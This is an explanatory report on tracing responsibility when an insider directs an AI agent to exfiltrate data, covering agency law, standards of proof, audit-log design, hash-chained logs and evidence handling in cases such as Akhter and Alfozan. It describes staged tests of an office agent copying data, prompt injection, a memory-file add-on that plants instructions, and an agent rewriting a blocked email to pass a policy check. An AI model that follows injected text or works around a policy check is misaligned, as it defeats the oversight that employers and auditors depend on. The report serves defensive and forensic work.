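# Attributing responsibility when a human directs an AI agent to commit an insider breach

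## The people, the software and the questions to be answered

An insider breach occurs when an insider takes, discloses, alters or destroys an organisation's data against its rules or the law. An insider is someone who has, or recently had, legitimate access to the organisation's systems, such as an employee, a contractor or a person who left last week. Some insiders now do this through an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as file systems, email or databases. The insider types an instruction and the software copies or deletes the data, often under a login that is not the insider's own. The records then show only the program's actions, and nobody can prosecute, dismiss or sue a program. Attribution means tracing those actions back to the people involved and deciding what each of them is responsible for.

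CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as any person with past or present authorized access to an organisation's resources, or with inside knowledge of them. This includes a repair technician with a badge. The agency revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026 and added material on AI that people use to manipulate or deceive, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports. Some in the security industry also count machine accounts and AI agents as insiders, including Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, who is quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. This broader definition is sensible for monitoring, since a program with valid credentials can do as much damage as a person who has them. But it is unhelpful for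 assigning responsibility, because a program has no job to lose and no money to pay compensation.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes the same trouble on a larger scale. Computer scientists use it, roughly, for a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective, while lawyers use it for a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the two meanings, taking the legal one from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law. The Restatement describes a relationship of trust in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another act for them and under their control, and the other consents. The legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, so a contract the agent signs can bind the principal, whereas the computer scientist's agent is a tool that adds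 to what a person can do.

Software does not meet the legal definition of an agent because it is not a person. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, argues in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so it is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. This matters for insider breaches because an employer can sometimes escape vicarious liability, which is liability for an employee's wrong without any fault of its own, by showing that the employee had gone off on a "frolic" of their own. DeMott reasons that a program cannot go on a frolic, so if it malfunctions, even in a way its designer never anticipated, its user is in the same position under agency law as the user of any other broken tool.

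DeMott wrote around 2006, and software that can plan is not much like a fax machine. But Desai and Riedl, who consider current systems, still think it is a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Some scholars lean the other way. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should ascribe intentions to AI programs, although Desai and Riedl point out that they too end up asking which people should answer for the AI's use. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law would eventually need to grant legal personhood to software as it became more independent, though this remains a proposal.

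Employees are ordinarily legal agents of their employer and owe it a duty of loyalty, which means they must put its interests ahead of their own in their work. When an employee directs an AI agent to take the employer's data, the employee is the disloyal agent in the legal sense.

### From prompt to result

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the move from language models to AI agents as one from "copilots" to "autopilots". A language model alone returns text, so a person who wants help with a breach gets advice and must then act on it, whereas an AI agent also carries out the action. According to the Justice Department, the indictment of Muneeb Akhter, a former employee of a government contractor, alleges that he asked an AI tool for advice on how to clear system logs after deleting databases.

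An AI agent works in a loop. The employee types a prompt, and the agent's software passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns text, and if that text is formatted as a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request. This single action on another system, such as reading a file or sending a message, is a tool call. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle and notes that an agent may fetch tools and data several times in one job. A one-sentence prompt can therefore produce dozens of log entries, and the prompt itself may not appear in any of them.

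Each tool call on a protected system also needs credentials. The agent may use the employee's own permissions, in which case it can open only what the employee can open. Or it may run under a service account, a login that belongs to software and may have wider permissions than the person using the software. A service account is often simpler to set up, but the employee can then use the agent to reach records that the employee's own login cannot open, and the database will ordinarily record the service account's name instead of the employee's.

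Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a user and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorization. The comment period on the draft closed in April 2026. NIST has since summarized the comments on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and invited further feedback on a rolling basis. Investigators therefore do not yet have a finished guide from that project to measure an employer's set-up against.

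The insider needs very little skill. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports tests by DTEX on Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork. In one test the researchers had the agent summarise sales data and put the summary in a draft email, and in the other they had it archive selected files and transfer them. Each test took simple prompts and 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. Neither relied on a software flaw, as the agent had access to the company's documents, email and customer data. DTEX sells insider-risk monitoring, so it has an interest in the finding. The two staged scenarios show that an ordinary user could do this, but not how often insiders do.

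### An invented case

This case and its figures are fictional. Dana, a sales analyst about to join a competitor, is allowed to read 8,000 of her company's customer records. The company's AI agent runs under a service account that can read 40,000. Dana tells the agent to copy all 40,000 to her private storage, and it does so in 14 tool calls over 22 minutes. The company spends $90,000 responding to the breach, and its customers lose $600,000.

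Dana could have opened 8,000 of the 40,000 records on any working day, so her wrong with those was taking them. Her own login could not open the other 32,000, and she got them only because the company had given her a tool that could open five times as many records as she could. Lawyers can reasonably argue either way about whether giving her the tool authorized that access. Of the losses, the company bore $90,000, and people who had no part in the events bore $600,000.

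Dana is the insider. Her employer is a victim, but it also chose the service account's permissions and may become a defendant. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the AI agent or the model inside it. It has probably never heard of Dana, but it influenced events earlier through what it trained the software to refuse and what records it built the software to keep. If one firm supplies the model and another the agent, there are two developers. The customers are also involved, though they may not know that the agent exists. The competitor would be involved too if it received or used the records, but the facts of the case don't show that it did.

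### Other ways the records could have left

In the case described, Dana gave the order. An investigator who finds 40,000 records in her storage does not know this at first, and the same 14 tool calls could have had a different cause.

The agent might have acted without direction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "errant tool" problem, in which the software exceeds its user's wishes. In one real case, a shopping agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. In an office, an employee might ask an agent to back up her own accounts, and it might copy everybody's to the wrong place. Such failures happen because nobody can list in advance everything they do not want done. Much legal writing about AI agents is concerned with this sort of failure, and Kolt's central question is whether agents can reliably, safely and ethically pursue the goals that users set for them. In a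 directed breach, the agent does pursue the user's goal, but that goal is itself wrongful. Riedl and Desai call this the "bad tool" problem, in which a person with bad aims uses an agent to act faster and on a larger scale.

Another possibility is that an outsider wrote the instruction. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as an incoming email or a shared document, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives both the employee's words and the stranger's words as text and does not reliably tell them apart. Booth and colleagues treat both preventing prompt injection and limiting its damage as unsolved problems. In Dana's case, the destination counts heavily against this explanation, since an outsider would have little reason to send stolen records to her own storage. If the records had gone to an unknown server,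 the explanation would deserve much more attention.

The last possibility is that the employee gave the instruction but made an honest mistake, such as picking the wrong folder or misreading what the agent was about to do. CISA's example of an accident is a mistyped email address that sends a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA distinguishes accidents from negligence, in which the insider generally knows the policy and ignores it. An employee who approves an agent's requests without reading them is probably negligent. An employer may well discipline that person, but the case is still very different from Dana's.

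These histories differ mainly in the text of the instruction and where it came from. CyberScoop points out that an organisation that does not log and audit its prompts may be unable to tell how a leak happened, or whether the agent went out of control or followed malicious instructions. Network monitoring can show that files moved, but seldom why. Without that evidence, a guilty insider can claim any of the innocent explanations, and an employee can be ruined even though their innocent explanation is true.

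### Four questions and their standards of proof

"Who is responsible?" sounds like one question. It is at least four, and each can have a different answer.

Who caused the act is a question of fact about the delegation chain, which runs from the person's instruction, through the AI agent and its tools, to the system affected. The standard of proof is that of the proceeding in which the question arises. The question can have more than one true answer. Nothing would have moved without Dana's prompt, but 32,000 of the records would have stayed where they were if the service account's permissions had been narrower. The prompt and the permissions were both causes, though only Dana intended to take anything.

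The act was an offence if a person's conduct and state of mind fit a criminal statute. On conduct, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises a preliminary appellate ruling from August 2026 that the user, not the AI company, "accessed" the computers an agent visited. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced", though not proof beyond all possible doubt. English judges tell juries that they must be sure. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, reasonable doubt cannot rest on pure speculation but can arise from a lack of evidence. A missing prompt log could therefore give jurors grounds for reasonable doubt.

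Dismissal is a matter between employer and employee, and the standard of proof is usually lower. In nearly all US states employment is "at will" by default, so an employer may dismiss someone on suspicion alone, unless the real reason is unlawful, such as discrimination. If a contract or union agreement requires just cause, the employer has to prove its case, and arbitrators differ on how strong the proof must be. In the United Kingdom, tribunals have followed *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978) in asking whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer can meet that test and still be wrong about what happened. Each EU member state has its own dismissal law.

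Civil courts decide who pays, and the usual US standard is the preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* defines this as "more probably true than not true", or anything better than even odds. The UK's "balance of probabilities" means the same thing. Suppose the company never logged Dana's prompt and has only the database log, proof that the storage was hers and her letter of acceptance to the competitor. On that evidence, a civil jury could find that she probably gave the instruction and hold her liable, while a criminal jury could acquit her, without either making an error. The offender is not always the one who pays. If Dana is the only offender and has no money, the customers will seek their $600,000 from her employer, and perhaps from the developer.

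## What has to be logged before a breach

An audit log is a time-stamped record of the actions taken on a system and the person or program that took them. Dana's employer probably keeps several, but they may not contain what an investigator needs. The database log records only the service account, and if no other system recorded Dana's name and prompt at the time, nobody can recreate that evidence later.

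A bigger log does not make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a machine can check. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval before any bulk export. If its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule, even with a perfect list of exports.

### The minimum record

An investigator needs eight kinds of record to connect an agent's act to a person and to judge that person fairly.

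| Record | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| The user's verified identity | Which person started the job? |
| The full prompt | Did that person ask for this, or did the agent make a mistake or follow an outsider's text? |
| The agent's replies and warnings | What did the user know before the data moved? |
| Each tool call, with its parameters | Which records moved, and where did they go? |
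| The credential used | Did the agent use the employee's own permissions or wider ones? |
| Human approvals | Did anyone agree to this step, and to what exactly? |
| Model version and settings | Would the same software do the same thing again? |
| Synchronised times | In what order did events on different systems happen? |

An identity is verified if the person signed in, preferably with a second factor such as a code on a phone, and the agent's software passed that identity on to the log. If the agent uses a service account, this works only if the software records both the account's name and the person's. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cite estimates that software identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, so an account name alone often doesn't identify a particular person. When an agent works under the employee's own login, human and agent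 actions are hard to tell apart, according to *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, the security firm DTEX's own account of the tests described earlier. Analysts often have to work out which program started which.

Along with the sentence the employee typed, the full prompt includes standing instructions from the developer and the employer, earlier messages, and the text of any document or email the agent opens. A prompt injection would be somewhere in this other text, so the log should mark where each piece of text came from. In DTEX's tests, the user gave instructions from a phone, and the monitoring software on the office computer could not capture them. Employers should therefore collect prompts from the agent's own software or the developer's service.

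The log has to include the parameters of each tool call. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back. Such a log records that the action happened, but no one could reconstruct the action from it. In Dana's case, 14 entries reading "copy: success" would prove that the agent copied something 14 times, but not that it copied 40,000 records or that the destination was hers.

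The log should also include failed attempts. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the database query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was doing a routine job or getting around the policy. Warnings should be logged too. If the agent had told Dana that most of these records were outside her own access, and she had clicked "continue", that exchange would be much better evidence of what she knew than the copying itself.

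The model version matters because developers update hosted models often, and an expert who tests the agent six weeks after a breach may be testing different software. The logged settings should include the list of tools and whether anyone had switched off approval requests. Even with these records, a test may not reproduce the event. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for dividing responsibility among several AI agents. The system can rerun events exactly only with fixed models and tightly controlled software. On a hosted model, it can give only a statistical estimate from repeated runs.

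Clocks are easy to neglect. If Dana sends her prompt at 16:00 and the copying starts at 16:01, a database clock that is three minutes slow will record the copying at 15:58. Her lawyer could then argue that the agent began copying without her instruction.

### A sample entry

This invented entry records one of Dana's 14 tool calls. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data.

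```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T16:13:31.207Z",
  "session": "S-2291",
  "entry": 9,
  "user": "dana@company.example",
  "sign_in": "password and phone code, 15:52 UTC",
  "agent": "sales-assistant 3.2",
  "model_version": "M-4.1",
  "settings": "configuration 41",
  "prompt": {"stored_as": "P-2291-1", "hash": "4be7..."},
  "reply": {"stored_as": "R-2291-6", "hash": "d05a..."},
  "tool_call": "copy_records",
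  "parameters": {"records": "24001-27000",
                 "destination": "external storage, account 417"},
  "credential": "service account sales-agent-01",
  "approval": "user chose Continue, 16:13:02 UTC",
  "result": "success, 3000 records",
  "previous_hash": "9c1e..."
}
```

The entry names both Dana and the service account, so nobody has to infer one from the other. The prompt and the agent's reply are stored separately, where fewer people can open them. The entry links to both and includes a hash of each, so an auditor can check that the stored copy is genuine.

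### Logging duties in binding law

Several of the rules described below require some logs, but none expressly requires an ordinary employer to keep the prompts its staff give to an AI agent.

The EU's AI Act is the only one written for AI, and its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk either through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit, or through Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An office agent that looks up sales data and drafts emails is not high-risk merely because an employee could use it to steal data, so these duties probably don't apply to Dana's agent.

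The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk systems under the EU AI Act must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring by both the supplier after sale and the organisation that uses the system. The article specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, where the log must include the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, confirms that the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record, but lists finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour as one purpose of a log. For an AI agent, those inputs include prompts, so a supplier could reasonably conclude that it has to record them to satisfy Article 12, although the article does not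 say so.

The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must then each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, an employer that deploys it may have no logs to keep unless its contract gives it a copy.

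None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Kurtz and Krawiecka's paper gives the old date of August 2026, and Du and Chen write that the obligation is already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules has appeared. It covers quality management, so there is no official European standard for logs.

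Data-protection law already applies. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has kept its own version, requires security appropriate to the risk but does not mention logs. An employer also generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, including the approximate number of people affected where possible, and will struggle to do this without logs. In Dana's case, that number comes from the parameters of the tool calls.

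In the United States, logging duties depend on the industry. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They must give each user a unique identifier and must record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, but the rule leaves the details to them. They must also keep certain compliance documents for six years, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes raw logs.

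Securities law comes closest to covering prompts. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep communications about their business for at least three years. An email that an AI agent sends to a client can fall under the rule, like an employee's. It is less clear whether an instruction typed to software counts as a "communication", so a cautious firm would keep it. Listed companies must separately disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They need good records to make that decision, but the disclosure rule does not specify which records to keep.

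### Contracts, guidance and drafts

The most detailed requirements are in PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, which card companies and banks impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. It requires a log of every individual's access to that data, showing the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, whether it succeeded and what it affected. Businesses must synchronise their clocks and keep the logs for 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate use. A business that doesn't comply risks contractual penalties and may lose the ability to take cards. A log can meet the standard without including any of the prompts given to an AI agent.

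NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from which US federal agencies must choose to suit the risk to their systems. Contractors may have to follow it under their contracts, and for everyone else it is guidance. Its audit controls call for records of what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and the identity of any person or thing involved. Other controls cover system clocks, protecting the records from tampering, and retaining them. Each organisation chooses which events to log and how long to keep the records, so an agency could apply all of these controls and still have no record of what an employee asked an agent to do.

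Standards and guidance specifically for agents, including NIST's work on agent identity, are still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published several proposals, but none is mandatory. The IETF's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* notes that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the task or what the user intended, which is the gap Dana's employer faces.

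The most detailed of these proposals is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual submission that expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The August 2026 version requires 12 fields in every record, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action and its outcome. The user's identity is not among the 12. Every record must also show whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This would matter to an employer that says its agent checked permissions before exporting anything, because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check came first.

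### Tamper-evident logs

If administrators at Dana's employer gave the service account too much access, they have a motive to edit the company's log, and Dana's lawyer will point this out. Tamper-evident logging is one way to answer that objection.

It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different string, and no known method makes it practical to find other data with the same one. Sharif builds the chain as follows:

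1. The software writes the first entry, leaving the field for the previous hash empty.
2. It arranges that entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash, and computes the hash.
3. It writes the hash into the second entry.
4. It hashes the whole second entry, including the hash already inside it, and writes the result into the third. It continues like this to the end of the session.

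In Sharif's notation, the hash stored in record N is `hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`, where JCS is the fixed format and "hex" writes the hash in ordinary characters. To check the log, an auditor recomputes each record's hash and compares it with the one stored in the next record.

Suppose an administrator edits entry 9 so that the destination reads "backup server" instead of Dana's storage. The hash of entry 9 no longer matches the one recorded in entry 10. Correcting entry 10 changes its own hash, so entry 11 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash and produce a forged chain that passes the check. To prevent this, the employer needs a safeguard outside the administrator's control, such as a digital signature made with a key held elsewhere, or an outside service that certifies the latest hash and the time. Sharif's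 draft includes both as options.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by this kind of protection, from weakest to strongest: unprotected, accepting only new entries, hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper evidence. The added delay is little reason to go without it. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or roughly a tenth of a second over Dana's 14 tool calls.

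An intact chain shows that nobody altered the entries after the software wrote them. It cannot show that the entries were true or that every action was recorded. If the software fails to record a tool call, it links the entries on either side of the gap, and the chain still passes every check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a log may not distinguish a step that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

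Du and Chen's system can detect some gaps. Each message cites the hashes of the messages it responds to, so if someone deletes a message, later replies still refer to it. This works only for messages that entered the system. Du and Chen assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel, and they acknowledge that someone who has only the record cannot see an instruction given outside it. If Dana instructs the agent through a phone app that her employer does not log, the employer can have an unbroken chain of messages that does not include her prompt.

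A second, independent log is the most practical way to check that the agent's log is complete. If the database recorded 14 requests and the agent's log shows 13, the agent's log is missing at least one entry. It also helps if the agent does not write its own record. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that the agent cannot forge them, though an employer that runs the platform still could.

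### How much to keep, and for how long

A complete log is itself a security risk. If the employer stored everything the agent read, the log of Dana's session would contain a second copy of 40,000 customer records. Employees also paste passwords into prompts, and tool calls can include access keys, so a thief who gets into the log may get into other systems too. The sample entry therefore records the service account's name without its password, and a range of record numbers instead of the records. Software should also remove recognisable secrets from prompts before storing them. This is partly compulsory for card data, because PCI DSS generally forbids businesses to keep a card's security code, in logs or elsewhere, once the payment has gone through, even if the code is encrypted.

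Prompts are also more revealing than ordinary access records. People ask an AI agent about an illness, a quarrel with their manager or a job elsewhere, and very few of them will ever steal anything. The GDPR requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Workplace monitoring law may add further limits.

Sharif deals with this by leaving the text out. The draft's records hold hashes of prompts and tool-call parameters, and if someone later has to erase a record's content, a "tombstone" replaces it so that the chain survives. This protects employees well, but it removes most of what an investigator needs, because nobody can read a prompt from its hash. If investigators find the text of Dana's instruction on her phone, they can use the hash to confirm that the agent received exactly those words, but without the text they can learn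 almost nothing from it. The destination of the files would also be hashed. An employer that adopted this format would need to keep the text somewhere else.

The AI Act's minimum of six months is short for an insider breach. An employer may not learn of one until a competitor starts calling its customers, and the main US computer-misuse statute allows a civil claim within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. But keeping logs longer adds to the private material that a thief could steal or opposing lawyers could demand. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sample's log entries, with their names, times, destinations and hashes, for about two years, and to delete the separately stored prompts and replies after six to twelve months. Until then, staff could open the prompts and replies only for a documented reason and with a second person's approval. If the employer suspects a breach,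 it should immediately stop deleting anything relevant.

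## Preserving the evidence and finding the person behind the agent

When an employer suspects a breach, it has to stop any further loss and keep the records that could show who caused it. These aims can conflict, because the quickest ways to shut someone out may destroy evidence. If Dana's employer deletes her account, for example, it may also delete her conversations with the agent. A sensible order of work is:

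1. Suspend access for the person and the agent without erasing any sessions.
2. Copy the records that will disappear soonest.
3. Obtain what the developer holds.
4. Combine everything into one timeline.
5. Test explanations other than the suspect's guilt.
6. State how much confidence the evidence supports.

### Suspending access

The case of twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter shows what can happen when an employer closes one account and misses another. Both worked for a company in Washington, D.C. that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The company fired them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the alleged events of that afternoon and gives approximate times.

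| Time (p.m.) | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 | The company disables Sohaib's Windows account. |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect to the network and fails. Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access. |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it. |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database. |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. |
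| 5:14 | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb replies that he will clean up. |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear a server's logs. |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, after about 96 databases. |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to a USB drive. |

The brothers also still had their company laptops. Three days later, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator wiped both by reinstalling the operating system.

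The AI in this case answered questions, and nothing in the indictment suggests that it was connected to the company's servers. Prosecutors allege that the brothers used it when they did not know the database commands they needed. But prosecutors charge Muneeb himself with the deletions, and the first deletions came before the first question in the timeline. If Muneeb had given an AI agent access to the databases, investigators would have needed further evidence to connect its commands to him.

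A federal jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The department gave 9 September 2026 as his sentencing date and 21 years as the maximum sentence. The verdict covered only Sohaib, so it does not establish the charges against Muneeb. Investigators also need to look beyond the account that ran the commands, because a person can be guilty of conspiracy without deleting anything himself. Sohaib's own login had failed that afternoon.

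Dana's employer should therefore suspend all her access at once, including open sessions and the phone app. It also has to pause the agent, which runs under a service account and so may keep working after her account closes. Pausing is better than uninstalling, which could erase the conversation. Staff should check what their systems do automatically when an account closes, since some wipe the phone or schedule the mailbox for deletion. Someone should collect her company laptop the same day.

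### Copying the short-lived records

Investigators normally start by copying the data that will disappear soonest. With an AI agent, that is usually the current conversation and any temporary files, because the agent may run in a workspace that the software deletes when the job ends. Sign-in records and network logs come next, since many systems overwrite them within days or weeks. Investigators can usually copy the database log and backups last.

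If the agent has long-term memory, investigators also need to copy it early. Nian and colleagues scanned an open-source assistant and found an add-on that instructed the agent to change a memory file, which then influenced its behaviour in later sessions. An outsider could plant an instruction the same way, weeks before it takes effect. An investigator who copies only the session in which the records were taken would miss it.

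The investigator records who made each copy, when and from which system, and computes its hash. A matching hash later proves that nobody has changed the copy since then, but someone could have altered the log before it was collected, as Nian and colleagues point out about logs signed after the event. Since the company's administrators may have a motive to edit the log, an outside examiner, or at least a second person, should make the copies.

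### Prompts held by the developer

If Dana used the company's account, the employer can export the conversation or ask the developer for it under their contract. It should ask on the first day, because developers may keep business customers' prompts for only a few weeks, and under some contracts they keep none.

The records are harder to obtain if the person directing the agent used a private account. Under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 federal statute on disclosing customers' communications, the police can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can renew the request once. They don't need a court order for this, but they need further legal process to see the records. With a subpoena, they can get basic account details such as the subscriber's name, connection times and means of payment. To read the contents of messages, they generally need a warrant, for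 which a judge must find probable cause.

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, so whether it covers prompts is debatable. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as "electronic communications", even with no person at the other end. They have also accepted search queries as the "contents" of such communications. A prompt is much like a search query, and the model's reply also conveys the substance of the exchange. Pfefferkorn concludes that AI companies fall under the Act and that the government must get a warrant.

 

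The conclusion about the warrant is the weakest step. The Act's disclosure rules apply to two kinds of provider: an electronic communication service, which lets users send and receive communications, and a remote computing service, which offers storage or processing to the public. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue, which sold flights through its website, was neither. An AI company is a better fit because it sells processing. But if it is only a remote computing service, the Act's text lets the government obtain contents with a subpoena or a lesser court order after notifying the customer. The argument for requiring a warrant would then depend on the Fourth Amendment, which a federal appeals court applied to stored email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010).

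In practice, federal agents have used warrants. Pfefferkorn describes a warrant that Homeland Security investigators served on OpenAI. It cited the Act, though the citation may have been boilerplate. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to the chatbot Grok from its developer, xAI. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. An investigator with probable cause has little reason to try anything less than a warrant, since a court might later exclude evidence obtained without one.

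Sometimes investigators have the text of a prompt and want to know who typed it. They could seek what Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant, under which a developer would search all its users' conversations. Such a search could expose many innocent people. OpenAI's policy also requires that requests unambiguously identify the account. Pfefferkorn wrote while *Chatrie*, a case about similar searches of location data, was before the Supreme Court, and doubted that any result would settle the question for AI.

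If the Act does cover AI companies, it also restricts employers. Courts have generally held that a provider may not hand over message contents in response to a private party's civil subpoena. Dana's employer would therefore have to sue her and ask the court to order her to produce her own chat history. The employer should not open her private account, even if her work laptop is still signed in to it. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court held that an employer had violated the Act by using a password saved on its computer to read a former employee's private email.

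Under a treaty with the United States, British police can ask a judge for an overseas production order to obtain data held by US companies. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation, which applies in most of the EU, has let judicial authorities in one member state order many online service providers in another to produce data directly.

### Using the logs in court

A party that offers a log as evidence must first authenticate it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. An engineer can testify about how the system creates its records and why they are accurate. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can instead provide a written certification of system records or of copies checked by hash. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object. If the judge admits the log, the jury still decides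 how much of it to believe.

The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. It applies to statements by people, so it generally doesn't cover entries that software writes automatically. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit took this view of a map marker generated by Google Earth. Dana's prompt is a person's words, but her opponents can use it against her as her own statement if they can show that she wrote it.

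That last condition can decide a case. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), another federal appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that a social-media profile with the defendant's name and photograph was his. A prompt from Dana's account could face the same objection, even if it were perfectly preserved.

English criminal courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. They convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters partly on faulty data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. EU member states apply their own rules of evidence.

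### From an account to a person

A login shows that someone had the right credentials. The Akhter indictment alleges that Muneeb used stolen passwords to enter victims' email accounts hundreds of times. The email providers' logs would ordinarily have shown logins under the victims' accounts.

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, raises the problem within a family. Everything in the case so far is an allegation. Prosecutors charged him in October 2026 with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

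The FBI's affidavit describes prompts about building a recorder, sent between 24 and 30 September from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. The complaint does not charge her. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that the account contained a reference to Alfozan's own chatbot account and had unique identifiers and internet addresses in common with it. About six weeks before those prompts, Alfozan had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met.

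Shared internet addresses are weak evidence of which spouse typed the prompts, since people who live together usually share a connection. The unique identifiers could be stronger evidence if they belong to a device that only he used. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege his wife left for Saudi Arabia in October, which may make it harder to get her account of who used the chatbot.

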